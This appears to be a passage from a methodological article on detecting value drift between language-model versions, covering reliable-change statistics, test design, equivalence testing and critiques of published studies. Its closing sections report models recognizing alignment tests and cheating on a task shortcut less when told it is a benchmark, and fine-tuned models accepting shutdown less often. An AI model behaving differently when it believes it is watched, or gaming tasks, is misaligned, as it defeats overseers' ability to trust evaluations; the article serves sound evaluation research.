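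A change is the difference between two scores, each with its own error. If the errors are independent and equally large, the standard error of the difference is √2 × SEM, here 0.28. The Reliable Change Index (RCI) divides the observed change by this number. Jacobson and Truax introduced its current form in 1991 to judge whether a single patient had changed, and *Significant individual change should be used as a lower bound* gives it as

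RCI = (X₂ − X₁) / (√2 × SEM)

If nothing has changed, the index falls outside ±1.96 5% of the time, so clinicians usually treat a value outside that range as a reliable change. A drop in the caring score from 1.1 to 0.9 gives an index of −0.71, which is well inside the range. The score would have to change by 0.55 to reach the threshold. Clinicians who can accept more false alarms sometimes use ±1.65, which flags 10% of unchanged patients. That could suit an evaluator who investigates every alarm before acting on it.

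The threshold of 1.96 standard errors limits false alarms but not misses. If the true change is 0.55 points, random error will push the observed change below the threshold half the time. A true change must be 0.84 standard errors above the threshold to be detected 80% of the time, because 80% of a normal curve lies above the point 0.84 SDs below its mean. The minimum detectable change is therefore 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors of the difference, or 0.79 points in the example. Kaplan notes that a change must be 1.16 times as large to be detected 90% of the time, and 1.29 times as large to be detected 95% of the time.

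Medical researchers use a similar name and a similar number for the threshold for a reliable change. *Anchor-based evaluation of digital motor biomarkers from a 2-year observation*, a study of people with multiple sclerosis, defines this "minimal detectable change" as 1.96 × √2 × SEM, or 2.77 SEM. In the example, that is 0.55, which is smaller than the 0.79 needed to detect a change 80% of the time.

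### One threshold for every question

In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) applied the index to single questions. Cacioli gave 2,000 questions from a multiple-choice knowledge test, covering physics, law, psychology and economics, to two pairs of small models: Llama 3 and its update Llama 3.1, and Qwen 2.5 and its successor Qwen 3. Each model answered every question ten times at a temperature of 0.7. The study measured accuracy, not values, but the same statistics apply to a dilemma with two options.

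Average accuracy rose by only 1.6 points for Llama and 2.8 points for Qwen because gains on some questions were largely offset by losses on others. By the index, Llama improved on 11.0% of the questions and got worse on 10.3%, while Qwen improved on 15.3% and got worse on 12.7%. An average value score could hide the same kind of mixed change. Asking each question once at temperature 0, instead of taking ten samples, missed 42% of the changes that the index detected in Llama.

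Cacioli used a single standard error for all the questions in a pair. For Llama it was 0.085, so a question counted as changed if the share of correct answers moved by more than 1.96 × 0.085, or 0.167. With ten answers, that means a change of at least two correct answers. This threshold is far too low for a question that the model gets right half the time. If its chance of a correct answer stays at 0.5, the standard error of the difference between two sets of ten answers is √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 10), or 0.22, and the two shares will differ by 0.2 or more about half the time. A fair threshold would be 0.44, which requires the number of correct answers to change by at least five.

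Chalmers and Campbell (2025), in *Including Empirical Prior Information in the Reliable Change Index*, describe the same problem with clinical scores, where a constant standard error makes the index too strict near the ends of the scale and often too lenient in the middle. Cacioli acknowledges that a constant error is a simplification but considers it cautious, because using separate errors for easy, medium and hard questions flagged even more changes. However, the extra flags may all come from very easy and very hard questions, where the errors are small, and many flags in the middle may still be false.

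Cacioli's counts for Llama also conflict. The percentages for the full test correspond to 426 changed questions. The percentages calculated without the questions that both versions always got right or always got wrong correspond to 591. Removing questions cannot add changes, so the two counts probably use different thresholds.

Cacioli's permutation test doesn't show how many of the flags are noise either. Cacioli shuffled the version labels 1,000 times to see how many improvements and deteriorations chance would produce. The resulting cut-offs, 229 for Llama and 299 for Qwen, are almost exactly what coin tosses would give if they decided the direction of 426 and 560 changes, respectively. This kind of test can show that improvements outnumber deteriorations, but not that the changes exceed noise.

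Much of the change is still real. About 300 of Llama's questions moved by 0.4 or more. If none of the 952 questions left after the exclusions had changed, chance would have moved at most 12% of them that far, or about 110. Among Qwen's changed questions, the median shift was 0.9, which chance can't explain. The problem is using a pooled error to flag individual questions. An evaluator who wants to identify the dilemmas on which a model's answers have really shifted should calculate each dilemma's error from its own answers, and collect many more than ten answers to each.

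### What repeating the same questions cancels

For an average over many questions, the evaluator can avoid assumptions about each one. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends calculating the change d for each question first and then using

standard error of the average change = SD(d) / √n

where n is the number of questions. Some dilemmas draw far more cost-benefit answers than others, but this difference cancels when both versions answer the same dilemmas. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calculates the gain for a programming test with 164 tasks. If the analysis ignores that two models attempted the same tasks, their scores have to differ by about 11 percentage points to be significantly different. Comparing them task by task lowers this to 8 points, and averaging repeated attempts as well lowers it to between 2 and 4.

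Wang also points out that if an evaluator cares only about one particular set of questions, only the randomness of the answers counts as error. To claim that a model's answers now favor tradition less in general, the evaluator must also allow for the possibility that other questions about tradition would have shown a different change. Miller's formula accounts for both sources of error, because both make d vary between questions.

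A lasting bias cancels too. If each score is the sum of a value T, a bias B and a random error E, the change between versions is

X₂ − X₁ = (T₂ − T₁) + (B₂ − B₁) + (E₂ − E₁)

If a wording raises both versions' ratings by 0.5 points, the bias term is zero. But if it raises the old version's ratings by 0.5 and the new version's by 0.1, the score falls by 0.4 even though the values are the same. Repeating the question with the same wording doesn't remove this false change, because repetition reduces only the random error.

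Biases differ between versions. In Huang's yes-or-no questions with "yes" printed first, the bias was −0.91 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning and between +0.07 and +0.12 for Sonnet 5. Suppose two versions with biases of −0.91 and +0.07 are both perfectly undecided about a dilemma. If an evaluator asks only whether they approve of the cost-benefit option, the old version will say "yes" about 5% of the time and the new one about 54%. Asking about approval and opposition equally often would remove this false change, but balanced questions can still distort the size of a change when a model leans one way.

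*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) examined a different task, essay grading, and found that all five model updates it studied changed how strictly the models graded. The direction of the change varied even within one model family, so an evaluator can't estimate how one update affected response bias and use that estimate to correct the results of the next.

### Drift of a known size

Researchers can test how much drift an instrument detects by deliberately creating some. Kaplan fine-tuned (trained further) two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, on 6,000 medical questions with answers, varying the share of subtly harmful answers from none to all. Earlier research had found that training on such answers can also change a model's behaviour on unrelated topics. Kaplan compared each model with one trained only on correct answers, to separate the effect of the harmful content from that of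 further training.

Kaplan's reference set has 30 questions on self-interest (whether a model declines resources it doesn't need), 30 on whether it accepts being stopped, and 35 harmful requests. The questions come in six paraphrases each, and the harmful requests have no paraphrases. Each version of each model answered everything twice, and a classifier model determined the percentage of aligned answers.

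Kaplan began with null tests, comparing two sets of answers from the same model, for which the true difference is zero. Across 40 combinations of model and settings, the two self-interest scores typically differed by about 3 points. The 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in two of the 40 cases, the 5% expected by chance. The classifier was not a major source of noise. It gave the same label 98.5% of the time when it scored 600 replies again, and it accounted for 2% to 16% of the variability in the self-interest comparisons.

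The minimum detectable change for self-interest was smaller when the model initially gave the aligned answer more often. Qwen with reasoning on gave it about 95% of the time, and the minimum was about 3 points. With reasoning off, Qwen gave it about 85% of the time, and the minimum was 6.5 to 8 points. Llama gave it about 63% of the time, and the minimum was 8 to 11 points. For the short set of harmful requests, the minimum was 11 to 23 points.

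The fine-tuned models then changed as follows, in percentage points on self-interest:

| Share of harmful answers in training | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | not tested |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | not tested |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 |

With reasoning on, the Qwen model trained on 75% harmful answers looked unchanged. With reasoning off, the same model gave the aligned answer 30 points less often. Kaplan also measured the models' internal activity with a published method that tracks traits such as power-seeking. In the 75% model, this measure had already moved 71% of the way to its value in the model trained only on harmful answers.

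A little reasoning hid most of the drift. In a separate run, the 75% model dropped 21 points without reasoning and 5 points after at most 256 tokens of it. This may be because the training examples contained no reasoning and so mainly changed the model's direct answers, or because reasoning gives the original safety training a chance to take effect. Kaplan found little sign that the model was concealing bad intentions, since less than 2% of replies had misaligned reasoning followed by an aligned answer.

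An evaluator who tests only one reasoning setting can get a stable score and still miss a large change, even with a precise instrument. Kaplan therefore recommends testing with reasoning both on and off. The detectable changes are only a rough guide for value questionnaires, because Kaplan measured safety-related dispositions in two small models.

The null tests also left out error from differences between servers. When Kaplan ran the unmodified Qwen on different rented servers, its self-interest score varied by up to about 3 points, which is as large as the smallest change the instrument could otherwise detect. One of these differences shrank from −2.8 to −0.3 points when Kaplan excluded replies that took no clear position, so the variation may come partly from how the classifier handles unclear answers. Two runs on one server underestimate the error of a comparison between March and June.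 The evaluator should spread the null tests over several days and, if possible, several servers.

Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *DRIFTLENS*, calibrated another measure in a similar way. They tested whether stored facts about a user, such as age or disability, change the values a model appeals to in its reasoning. For comparison, they added meaningless text, such as extra punctuation, to some prompts and a major life event, such as a bereavement, to others. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of their two drift scores rose 11% above the noise level with meaningless text and 78% with life events. The 78% rise shows that the measure can detect a large effect but not how small an effect it can detect, so Kaplan's graded doses are more informative.

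### Questions with room to move

A reference set works best if the model's answers to its questions are not already close to unanimous. Suppose an update lowers the log-odds of "yes" by 1 on every question. The answers then change by very different amounts:

| "Yes" before | "Yes" after | Answers needed from each version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 27% | 66 |
| 95% | 87% | 218 |
| 99% | 97% | about 1,000 |

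The last column gives the number of independent answers needed to detect the change 80% of the time. Near the end of the scale, the change shrinks faster than the noise, so detecting it takes more answers. By the same arithmetic, Kaplan calculates that distinguishing a misalignment rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent replies from each model. Many published misalignment rates are below 1%.

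Even with a finer rating scale, most scores can still be at the maximum. Kaplan had another model grade the replies from 1 to 7, but 97% of the replies from the Qwen model trained on correct advice, with reasoning on, scored 7. A value questionnaire has the same weakness if the model rates every caring item 6 out of 6. The caring score can then only fall, and a moderate weakening of the value may not change it.

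Saturated items, which the model answers the same way nearly every time, can still help detect behaviour that should never occur. But measuring drift requires mostly items that the model answers inconsistently. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that harmless rewording changes the answers to these items most easily, so each needs several wordings.

If an evaluator chooses such items from a first administration, some will look balanced or extreme partly by chance, and their scores will tend to move back the next time. In Cacioli's data, 163 of the Llama questions that started with at most 20% correct answers improved reliably and none got worse, partly because a score near zero can hardly fall. To avoid mistaking this effect for drift, the evaluator should select the items on one set of answers and then collect a fresh set as the baseline. Kaplan did something similar with whole topics. In a preliminary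 run covering seven dispositions, self-interest fell by about 18 points. Kaplan then wrote new self-interest questions, and on those the drop was 12 points.

### How many questions, forms and repeats

The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questions, so halving the smallest detectable change takes four times as many questions. If 30 questions are enough to detect a change of 8 points, detecting a change of 5 points takes 30 × (8/5)², or 77 questions, and detecting 4 points takes 120.

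Adding paraphrases cannot fully replace adding questions, because a model tends to treat all paraphrases of a question alike. In Kaplan's self-interest data, the correlation between answers to paraphrases of the same question multiplied the variance of a comparison by up to three, so 360 answers could contain only about as much information as 120 independent ones. Miller found a larger effect on a reading test with many questions about each passage. The correct standard error there was three times the one calculated by treating answers as independent, which corresponds to nine times the variance.

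The evaluator can work out a design by estimating each source of variation separately. With N questions, F forms of each and R runs of each form, given to both versions,

Var(average change) = τ²/N + φ²/(N × F) + 2σ²/(N × F × R)

Here τ is the standard deviation (SD) of the true change across questions, φ is its SD across different forms of the same question, and σ is the SD of single answers to one form. Suppose that, on a six-point scale, τ and φ are both 0.3 points and σ is 0.5 points.

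| Design | Answers per version | Detectable change in the value | Detectable change on these exact prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 questions, 1 form, 10 runs | 30 | 0.78 | 0.36 |
| 3 questions, 10 forms, 1 run | 30 | 0.62 | 0.36 |
| 30 questions, 1 form, 1 run | 30 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| 30 questions, 6 forms, 2 runs | 360 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The first design resembles an ordinary value questionnaire with three questions per value, repeated ten times. Asking 30 different questions once each gives the same number of answers but almost halves the smallest detectable change. Detecting the drop in the caring score from 1.1 to 0.9 would require a design like the last one, and centring would add a little more error. With only three questions, the evaluator could barely estimate how much the change varies between questions.

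The last column applies to claims about those exact prompts, where only the randomness of the answers counts as error. For such claims, the three designs with 30 answers are equally good. An evaluator who uses the last column's figures to claim that the model's values have changed overstates the precision.

Repeating questions helps most when the answers are noisy and the questions behave similarly. In Miller's example of a single test score, the questions' chances of a correct answer are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Asking each question twice cuts the score's variance by a third and asking it four times cuts it by half, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds. Lowering the temperature is not a substitute for repeats, because at temperature 0 every question in this example becomes either always right or always wrong, which triples the variance between questions.

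The formula leaves out the error that comes from the instructions, which all the questions usually share. A new version of the model may react to them differently. If this shifts the average score by an amount that varies across reasonable sets of instructions with an SD of 0.1, an evaluator who uses one set can't detect a general change smaller than about 0.28, however many questions there are. The only way to reduce this error is to use several sets of instructions.

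*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) shows that ignoring such shared effects makes intervals too narrow. Messing used language models to judge pairs of chatbot answers and drew samples of different sizes from the results. With one judge and one wording, the 95% intervals from samples of 2,000 pairs contained the average over all judges and wordings only 78% of the time. Larger samples made this worse because the intervals narrowed around the wrong number.

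Messing recommends a small pilot study to find the largest sources of error before choosing a design. In a set of safety ratings, the choice of judge and its interactions accounted for 73% of the variance of the average rating, and prompt wording for less than 0.5%. The 73% would mislead an evaluator looking for drift, because a judge's constant severity cancels out when two versions of a model are compared. The figure for prompt wording may not apply to value questions. In the same study, prompt wording mattered little on an ordinary knowledge test until Messing tried a prompt that didn't tell the model to answer with a letter. Some answers were then cut off, and counting them as wrong would have raised the share of variance due to prompts from about 3% to 70%.

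It is worth collecting extra answers in the first administration, since the evaluator will compare every later one with it. If March is the first administration and June collects the same number of answers, the variance of the change is proportional to 1 + 1, or 2. Quadrupling the number of March answers reduces this to 1 + ¼, which lowers the standard error of every later comparison by about a fifth. The extra answers are especially useful for a hosted model, because the company may withdraw the old version before anyone can test it again.

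### Testing nineteen values at once

The refined Schwartz questionnaire produces 19 value scores. If an evaluator tests each for change at the 5% level, an unchanged model will produce an average of about one false alarm per retest (19 × 0.05), or about 11 a year with monthly retests. If the errors were independent, 62% of retests would produce at least one false alarm, so the evaluator would see apparent drift in most months and could easily invent an explanation for it.

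The simplest correction divides the 5% by 19, which raises the threshold from 1.96 to about 3.0 standard errors and the minimum detectable change from 2.8 to about 3.85. Keeping the original sensitivity would require almost twice as many questions. A less strict method, which Fang and colleagues used for their ten kinds of user information, limits the expected share of false alarms among flagged changes. It suits a first screening of many values but still leaves some false alarms to check.

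A single overall score avoids the problem but can hide a large change in one disposition. In Kaplan's preliminary run, the overall score across seven dispositions fell by only 2.6 points, with an interval from −8.2 to +2.4, while self-interest fell by about 18. A single total would be even less useful for Schwartz's values, because centring makes some values fall whenever others rise.

A better plan is to name one or two values of interest before the retest and treat changes in other scores as possible drift. The evaluator can then check those changes with fresh answers from both versions of the model. Fresh answers from only the new version are a weaker check, because an unusually high score on the first test will make later scores look like a decline even if the model hasn't changed.

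### When "no significant change" means no change

A change too small to be statistically significant may still be real. The less data an evaluator collects, the more likely a real change is to go undetected, so a poor instrument would make almost any model look stable. Huang labels such results "not detected" and says they are not evidence of equivalence. Fang and colleagues are less careful. They found a nonsignificant 11% increase for Sonnet 4.6 with meaningless text and conclude that their measure does not respond to such text, but they do not report how large an effect they could have missed.

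To show that a model has stayed the same, the evaluator must first choose the largest change that would be too small to matter, called the equivalence bound. The evaluator may then claim that the score has not changed by more than the bound if the whole 90% confidence interval for the change lies between minus and plus that amount. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the method combines two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one against a large fall and one against a large rise.

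Kaplan (2026) used this method in *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* to test whether cheaper ways of running a model make its answers worse. Before the experiment, Kaplan chose a bound of 0.3 points on a seven-point quality scale. With 220 prompts, the interval for an average was about ±0.11 points, which is narrow enough for this bound. An interval of ±0.05 would have required about 1,100 prompts.

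A difference can also be statistically significant and still lie within the bound. One method tested in that study leaves the model's output probabilities unchanged apart from rounding, so its true effect should be almost zero. For a Llama model, however, the measured difference was −0.14, with a 95% interval from −0.27 to −0.01. This could be a false positive, which one such test in twenty will give, or the result of a software fault. Either way, the whole interval lies within ±0.3, so any loss of quality is smaller than the amount Kaplan had decided would matter.

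The drift experiment shows the difference between a well-supported null result and an uninformative one. For the Qwen model trained on 75% harmful answers, with reasoning on, the 90% interval for the change in self-interest ran from −2.9 to +0.9 points. That is good evidence against a change of more than 5 points under those settings. For the model trained on 25% harmful answers, with reasoning off, the interval ran from −9.2 to +0.3, which is also not significant but is compatible with a drop of 9 points. Kaplan used 5 points as the reference for "no effect" while planning the experiments but did not formally fix it as a bound in advance, which matters because an evaluator who sees the interval first can always choose a bound that fits.

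A failed equivalence test does not prove that something changed. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, none of the five model updates passed the test for unchanged agreement with human graders. For four of them, the interval for the change in agreement excluded zero, so agreement had changed. For the fifth, an update of Llama, the interval ran from −0.013 to +0.030, and the paper rightly calls the result inconclusive.

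Suppose the evaluator decides that changes of less than 0.2 in the caring score don't matter. With three questions asked ten times each, the 90% interval for the change would be about ±0.46, too wide to fit within ±0.2 even if the model had not changed. With 30 questions, six forms and two runs, the interval would be about ±0.12, and the evaluator could confirm that an unchanged model was stable a little more than three times in four.

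## Reported value changes between model versions

Several research groups have given the same questions to successive versions of a model and reported that its values or politics had changed. That conclusion is justified only if the scores moved by more than measurement error and nothing else that affects the answers changed.

*Turning right?* (2025), by researchers at Peking University and Renmin University, compared versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, according to Gizmodo. Euronews (2025) reports that the researchers asked each model the 62 questions of the Political Compass more than 3,000 times. The models' answers remained on the libertarian left but had moved significantly to the right over time.

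*Evaluating Biases in Large Language Models Over Time* (Aksoy, Weber and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 on politics and personality. The study used dated model names, so that OpenAI could not swap the model partway through, and several prompts for each questionnaire. The newer models leaned less to the left. The study collected 4,000 answers, or 1,000 per model. A predecessor, *Is GPT-4 Less Politically Biased than GPT-3.5?* (2024), used the Political Compass and a 50-item personality test. If the newer study used questionnaires of the same length, each model answered each question about nine times, across different prompts and roles.

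*Changing Tunes* put 200 political questions to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI every week for 36 weeks. It found a small shift to the right that often coincided with new releases. Naser (2026) tracked moral values across released versions of 14 models.

In *The Moving Target*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested three generations each of four families of small open models (Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma). Their five benchmarks cover truthfulness, bias and safety, and most have correct answers, so they don't measure values directly. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) deliberately made models harmful and then partly reversed the change. At each stage they gave the models the MFQ-2, a revised Moral Foundations Questionnaire with 36 statements covering six foundations.

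| Study | Same questions each time | Repeats | Equivalent forms | Null test | Smallest detectable change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Turning right?* | Yes, 62 | Over 3,000 per model | – | – | – |
| Aksoy and colleagues | – | 4,000 answers in total | Several prompts | – | – |
| Naser | – | – | – | – | Not stated |
| *Changing Tunes* | Yes, 200 | Weekly for 36 weeks | – | – | – |
| Fan and colleagues | Yes, 200 per benchmark | One per template | Three templates | Simulated | Not stated |
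| Vaugrante and colleagues | Yes, 36 | Ten per statement | One prompt | None | Not stated |

The entries come from the papers' abstracts, except those for *Turning right?* and Naser, which come from other writers' accounts. A dash means that the source does not give the answer, though the researchers may still have made the check. None of the sources mentions whether the questions stayed in the same order.

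Null tests are rare in this field. According to Kaplan, the closest published counterpart is a comparison of the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which also reported how often one version disagreed with itself (2.8% and 7.0%). *Mapping the Moral Foundations of Machines* (Oliver, Crawley and colleagues, 2026) found mostly stable moral profiles in six models. A report of stability needs a null test and a stated resolution just as much as a report of change does.

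### A simulated baseline

Fan and colleagues found that scores changed by an average of 8.0 percentage points, up or down, from one generation to the next. To estimate how much change chance alone would produce, they pooled the three generations of each family, calculated one success rate for each benchmark and template, and simulated 5,000 sets of results in which every generation had that rate. The average change in these simulations was 2.2 points.

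This is not a null test, because no model was run twice. With greedy decoding, a second run would probably have given nearly identical answers anyway. The simulation is closer to an estimate of the error from giving each generation a different random set of questions.

The simulation also treats the three templates as independent. Each score is then based on 600 independent answers, about 56% of them correct, and the standard error of a change is √(2 × 0.56 × 0.44 / 600), or 2.9 points. The average size of a random change is about 0.8 times that, or 2.3 points, close to the simulated figure. If a model answered each question the same way under all three templates, only 200 answers would be independent, and the average random change would be about 4 points. Reusing the same questions for every generation reduces the error. Either way, 8 points is too large to attribute to chance.

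Part of the change could come from model size, since some model families grew between generations. But scores still changed by an average of 7.7 points when size stayed constant. The changes also did not follow a steady trend. Qwen's score on a truthfulness test rose from 42.5% to 51.3% and then fell to 24.7%, so one generation's score was a poor predictor of the next.

### Three thousand answers to one form

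Repeating a test 3,000 times measures a model's average score on that wording of the test very precisely. Researchers often calculate the uncertainty by resampling, which means drawing many new samples from the recorded answers and seeing how much the average varies. If all the recorded answers came from one wording, the new samples contain no answers to other wordings, so the resulting confidence interval leaves out the effect of wording.

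The Political Compass runs from −10 to +10 on each axis. Suppose single tests of a model have a standard deviation of 1 point, and an evaluator uses one wording to run 3,000 tests on each of two versions. The standard error of the change for that wording is √(2 × 1² / 3,000), or 0.026 points. If the change also varies between reasonable wordings with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the standard error for the average change across all such wordings is √(0.026² + 0.5²), or 0.50 points. An observed shift of 0.6 points is 23 standard errors from zero for the wording tested, but only 1.2 for the average across wordings. Dividing each version's 3,000 tests among the same ten wordings would reduce the error for that average from 0.50 to 0.16 points.

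Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025) found in *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* that standard generation settings hardly affected models' scores on the test, while prompt phrasing and fine-tuning changed them significantly.

The agreement between studies is better evidence for a rightward shift. *Turning right?*, Aksoy and colleagues, and *Changing Tunes* all found movement in that direction, and *Changing Tunes* used its own questions and models from three companies. There is also no reason to expect random noise to coincide with release dates.

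But a left-leaning model's score will also move right if the model only becomes less decisive. *Changing Tunes* found more hedging over time, which fits this explanation. An evaluator can test it by looking separately at questions where the old version took the right-wing side. If the model has only become more cautious, those answers should move left, toward the middle. If its politics have moved right, the answers should stay where they were or move further right. As with any items chosen by their scores, the evaluator should measure the change on fresh answers.

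### When the models really had changed

Vaugrante and colleagues fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on either 800 trivia questions with wrong answers or 6,000 programming tasks with insecure code. As in Kaplan's experiment, the harmful behavior spread to unrelated topics. They then trained the same models again on correct answers or secure code.

To measure harmfulness, they asked 320 provocative questions ten times each and kept the most harmful reply to each question. They rescaled the MFQ-2 answers so that −0.5 is fully on the side the original model favored when describing its own morals, and +0.5 is fully on the opposite side. The table gives averages over the three model sizes.

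| Models | Harmfulness, 0 to 1 | MFQ-2 score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0.07 | −0.17 |
| After wrong trivia answers | 0.71 | +0.09 |
| After correct trivia answers | 0.43 | −0.30 |
| After insecure code | 0.39 | −0.29 |
| After secure code | 0.24 | −0.12 |

The first change showed clearly in the questionnaire scores. If the rescaling is linear, the move from −0.17 to +0.09 is about one point on the five-point answer scale.

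In the other results, the MFQ-2 score did not track harmfulness. The models trained on insecure code became much more harmful, yet their score moved in the opposite direction, further toward the side the original models favored. Retraining the trivia models on correct trivia moved their score past its starting point, but they were still far more harmful than the originals. An evaluator with only the questionnaire would probably have concluded that the insecure code had done no harm and that the retraining had fully repaired the trivia models.

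Sampling noise can't explain the shifts in the wrong direction. Even if single answers varied with a standard deviation of a full point, the average of 360 answers from one model would have a standard error of 0.05 points, or about 0.013 on the rescaled score. The shifts were about ten times as large. Vaugrante and colleagues attribute the inconsistency to ambiguous statements in the MFQ-2 and note that the code models often gave random or irrelevant output. The two measures also capture different things, because one keeps the worst of ten replies and the other averages them. A model can also become more harmful without changing its views on every moral foundation, so it is unclear how far its purity score, for example, should have moved.

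Asking the models directly how harmful they were worked better. Across 15 original, misaligned and realigned models, these self-ratings correlated at 0.79 with measured harmfulness, which weakens Kaplan's case against asking a model to describe itself. But the self-ratings also recovered before the models' behavior did. After the trivia models were retrained, their average self-rating was 0.14, while their measured harmfulness was still 0.43.

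The study had no group of original models trained only on correct answers, so it can't isolate the effect of further training itself. That effect may be considerable, since Kamal and colleagues found that fine-tuning on politically neutral text shifted Political Compass scores about as much as fine-tuning on political text. The reversal after retraining is some evidence that the content mattered, because a general effect of training would more likely have pushed the score further in the same direction. Control models like Kaplan's would show whether it did, but people outside a company can't train them for its model updates.

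Deliberate training doesn't guarantee a large change in a model's values. In *Value Drifts*, training a model to oppose abortion raised the probability of opposing answers by 0.68 with one method and by 0.07 with another. Researchers who use deliberate training to test a questionnaire therefore need a separate measure of how much the model changed.

### Refusals

A model's average score can change between versions because the new version answers a different set of questions, even if its answers to the shared questions stay the same. Suppose a model averages 3.0 on 15 items and 5.0 on five others, on a six-point scale, for an overall average of 3.5. If an update makes it refuse those five items, the average of its remaining answers is 3.0.

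*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) reports on 7,500 conversations with six AI systems in which simulated users first revealed a randomly assigned political identity. On abortion, Claude took a position for strongly conservative users 35% of the time and for almost nobody else. Between versions 3 and 4.3, Grok stopped accommodating liberal users on abortion but continued to accommodate conservatives. Its average position stayed flat, so an audit of the average alone would have missed the change.

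Evaluators can control for refusals by reporting them separately for each question and type of user, then comparing the versions on the questions that both answered. In the example above, the difference on those questions is zero. Evaluators can also fill in the refused items with the lowest possible answer and then with the highest. The new average would then be between 2.5 and 3.75, a range that includes the old 3.5, so the drop to 3.0 is not evidence of a change in values.

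### Answers in the wrong format

New versions may follow the answer format more or less reliably than old ones, which can affect the measured change. In the audit by Fan and colleagues, the software could read 98.6% of answers on average, but counting unreadable answers as wrong instead of excluding them raised the average change between generations from 8.0 to 8.9 points.

The software could also record the wrong answer. One of the three templates invited the model to reason first, and the software took the last option letter in the reply, but replies were limited to 64 tokens. A newer model that reasons at greater length could run out of space before its conclusion, and the software would then record a letter the model had only mentioned along the way. This might have contributed to Qwen's fall on the truthfulness test, but it probably doesn't explain all of it. If the score on that template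 started near the average of 51.3% and dropped to zero, the average over three templates would fall by about 17 points, but the actual drop was 26.6 points.

A later experiment by Kaplan suggested that repeating a question whenever the reply ran out of tokens had hidden part of the change between versions. To detect such problems, an evaluator should keep the complete replies, read a sample from each version, and calculate the change twice, once excluding unusable answers and once counting them. Repeating the test with a higher token limit for both versions would show whether the limit affects the result.

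### Different reasoning settings

A newer version may reason by default where the older one answered immediately. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had no separate reasoning stage, but GPT-5.2 can use one. If the evaluator accepts the defaults when comparing such models, both the model and the reasoning setting can differ.

Reasoning hid most of the drift in Kaplan's fine-tuned Qwen model, but part of that effect may depend little on the reasoning's content. Replacing the reasoning with meaningless text appeared to hide roughly half as much drift as real reasoning did, though this estimate is uncertain. The amount of reasoning doesn't always matter. In Vasilyev's data, Claude Opus 5's political judgments at two effort levels differed by 0.38 points on the same day, about as much as two runs at the same level could differ.

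An evaluator comparing two model versions should test both with reasoning off. If both can reason, the evaluator should also test them with reasoning on and the same token limit, and check that they did reason. If the scores differ only at the default settings, the update has changed what users receive, but the change may come entirely from the reasoning setting.

### Familiar questions

A newer model's training data may contain more published questionnaires, and more articles about how chatbots answer them, than an older model's. On a test with correct answers, familiarity with the questions should usually raise the score. Fan and colleagues did not check for familiarity directly, but they point out that 47.5% of the scores fell from one generation to the next, which simple memorization would not explain. Value questionnaires have no correct answers, so familiarity could move a score in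 either direction.

Developers also have reason to train models on political questions. Timoneda describes an OpenAI bias test that uses about 500 prompts, each written with five different political slants. Training a model to do well on such a test could change its answers to the Political Compass without changing its judgments on less familiar political questions. Timoneda also cites a study in which most models leaned left on questionnaires but voted like moderates on 48 real Swiss referendums. One possible reason for that gap is that the models were more familiar with the questionnaires. Another is that voting on a specific law is a different task from rating a slogan.

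An evaluator can check whether familiarity with the published items affected the scores by writing new items that cover the same values and giving both sets to both model versions. If the caring score falls by 0.4 on the published items and by 0.1 on the new ones, something specific to the published items probably accounts for much of the drop. The new items must stay private, or the next version may be trained on them too. Paraphrasing the published items is a weaker control, because a model can recognize a well-known question even when it is reworded.

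### Recognizing a test

A model that recognizes a test may give the answers it expects the evaluator to want. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a trial of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The other 4% are too few for an evaluator to learn much by comparing the two groups.

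A model's recognition that it is being tested can bias its score only if it affects the answers. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses an analysis of internal activity in Anthropic's audits. The analysis linked test recognition to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema points out that these figures don't show how much the behavior changed or in which direction.

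Measured changes between model versions can be misleading if the versions react differently to being told they are being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment that measures this effect, though on cheating rather than values. peralice gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut, with and without a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. With the line, Fable 5.1 cheated 53% of the time and Fable 5.2 cheated 7% of the time, a drop of 46 percentage points. Without it, the rates were 57% and 34%, a drop of 23 points. Half of the apparent improvement with the line therefore comes from Fable 5.2's stronger reaction to being told about the test. The remaining 23 points could still be too high if Fable 5.2 sometimes recognized the test without being told. The results come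 from one task, and peralice calls them tentative.

Other evidence is more reassuring. Kaplan found that answers to the questions that looked most like tests drifted no less than answers to the others, and cited a study in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they mentioned being tested. But Kaplan's two models were small and had no training that encouraged them to hide anything.

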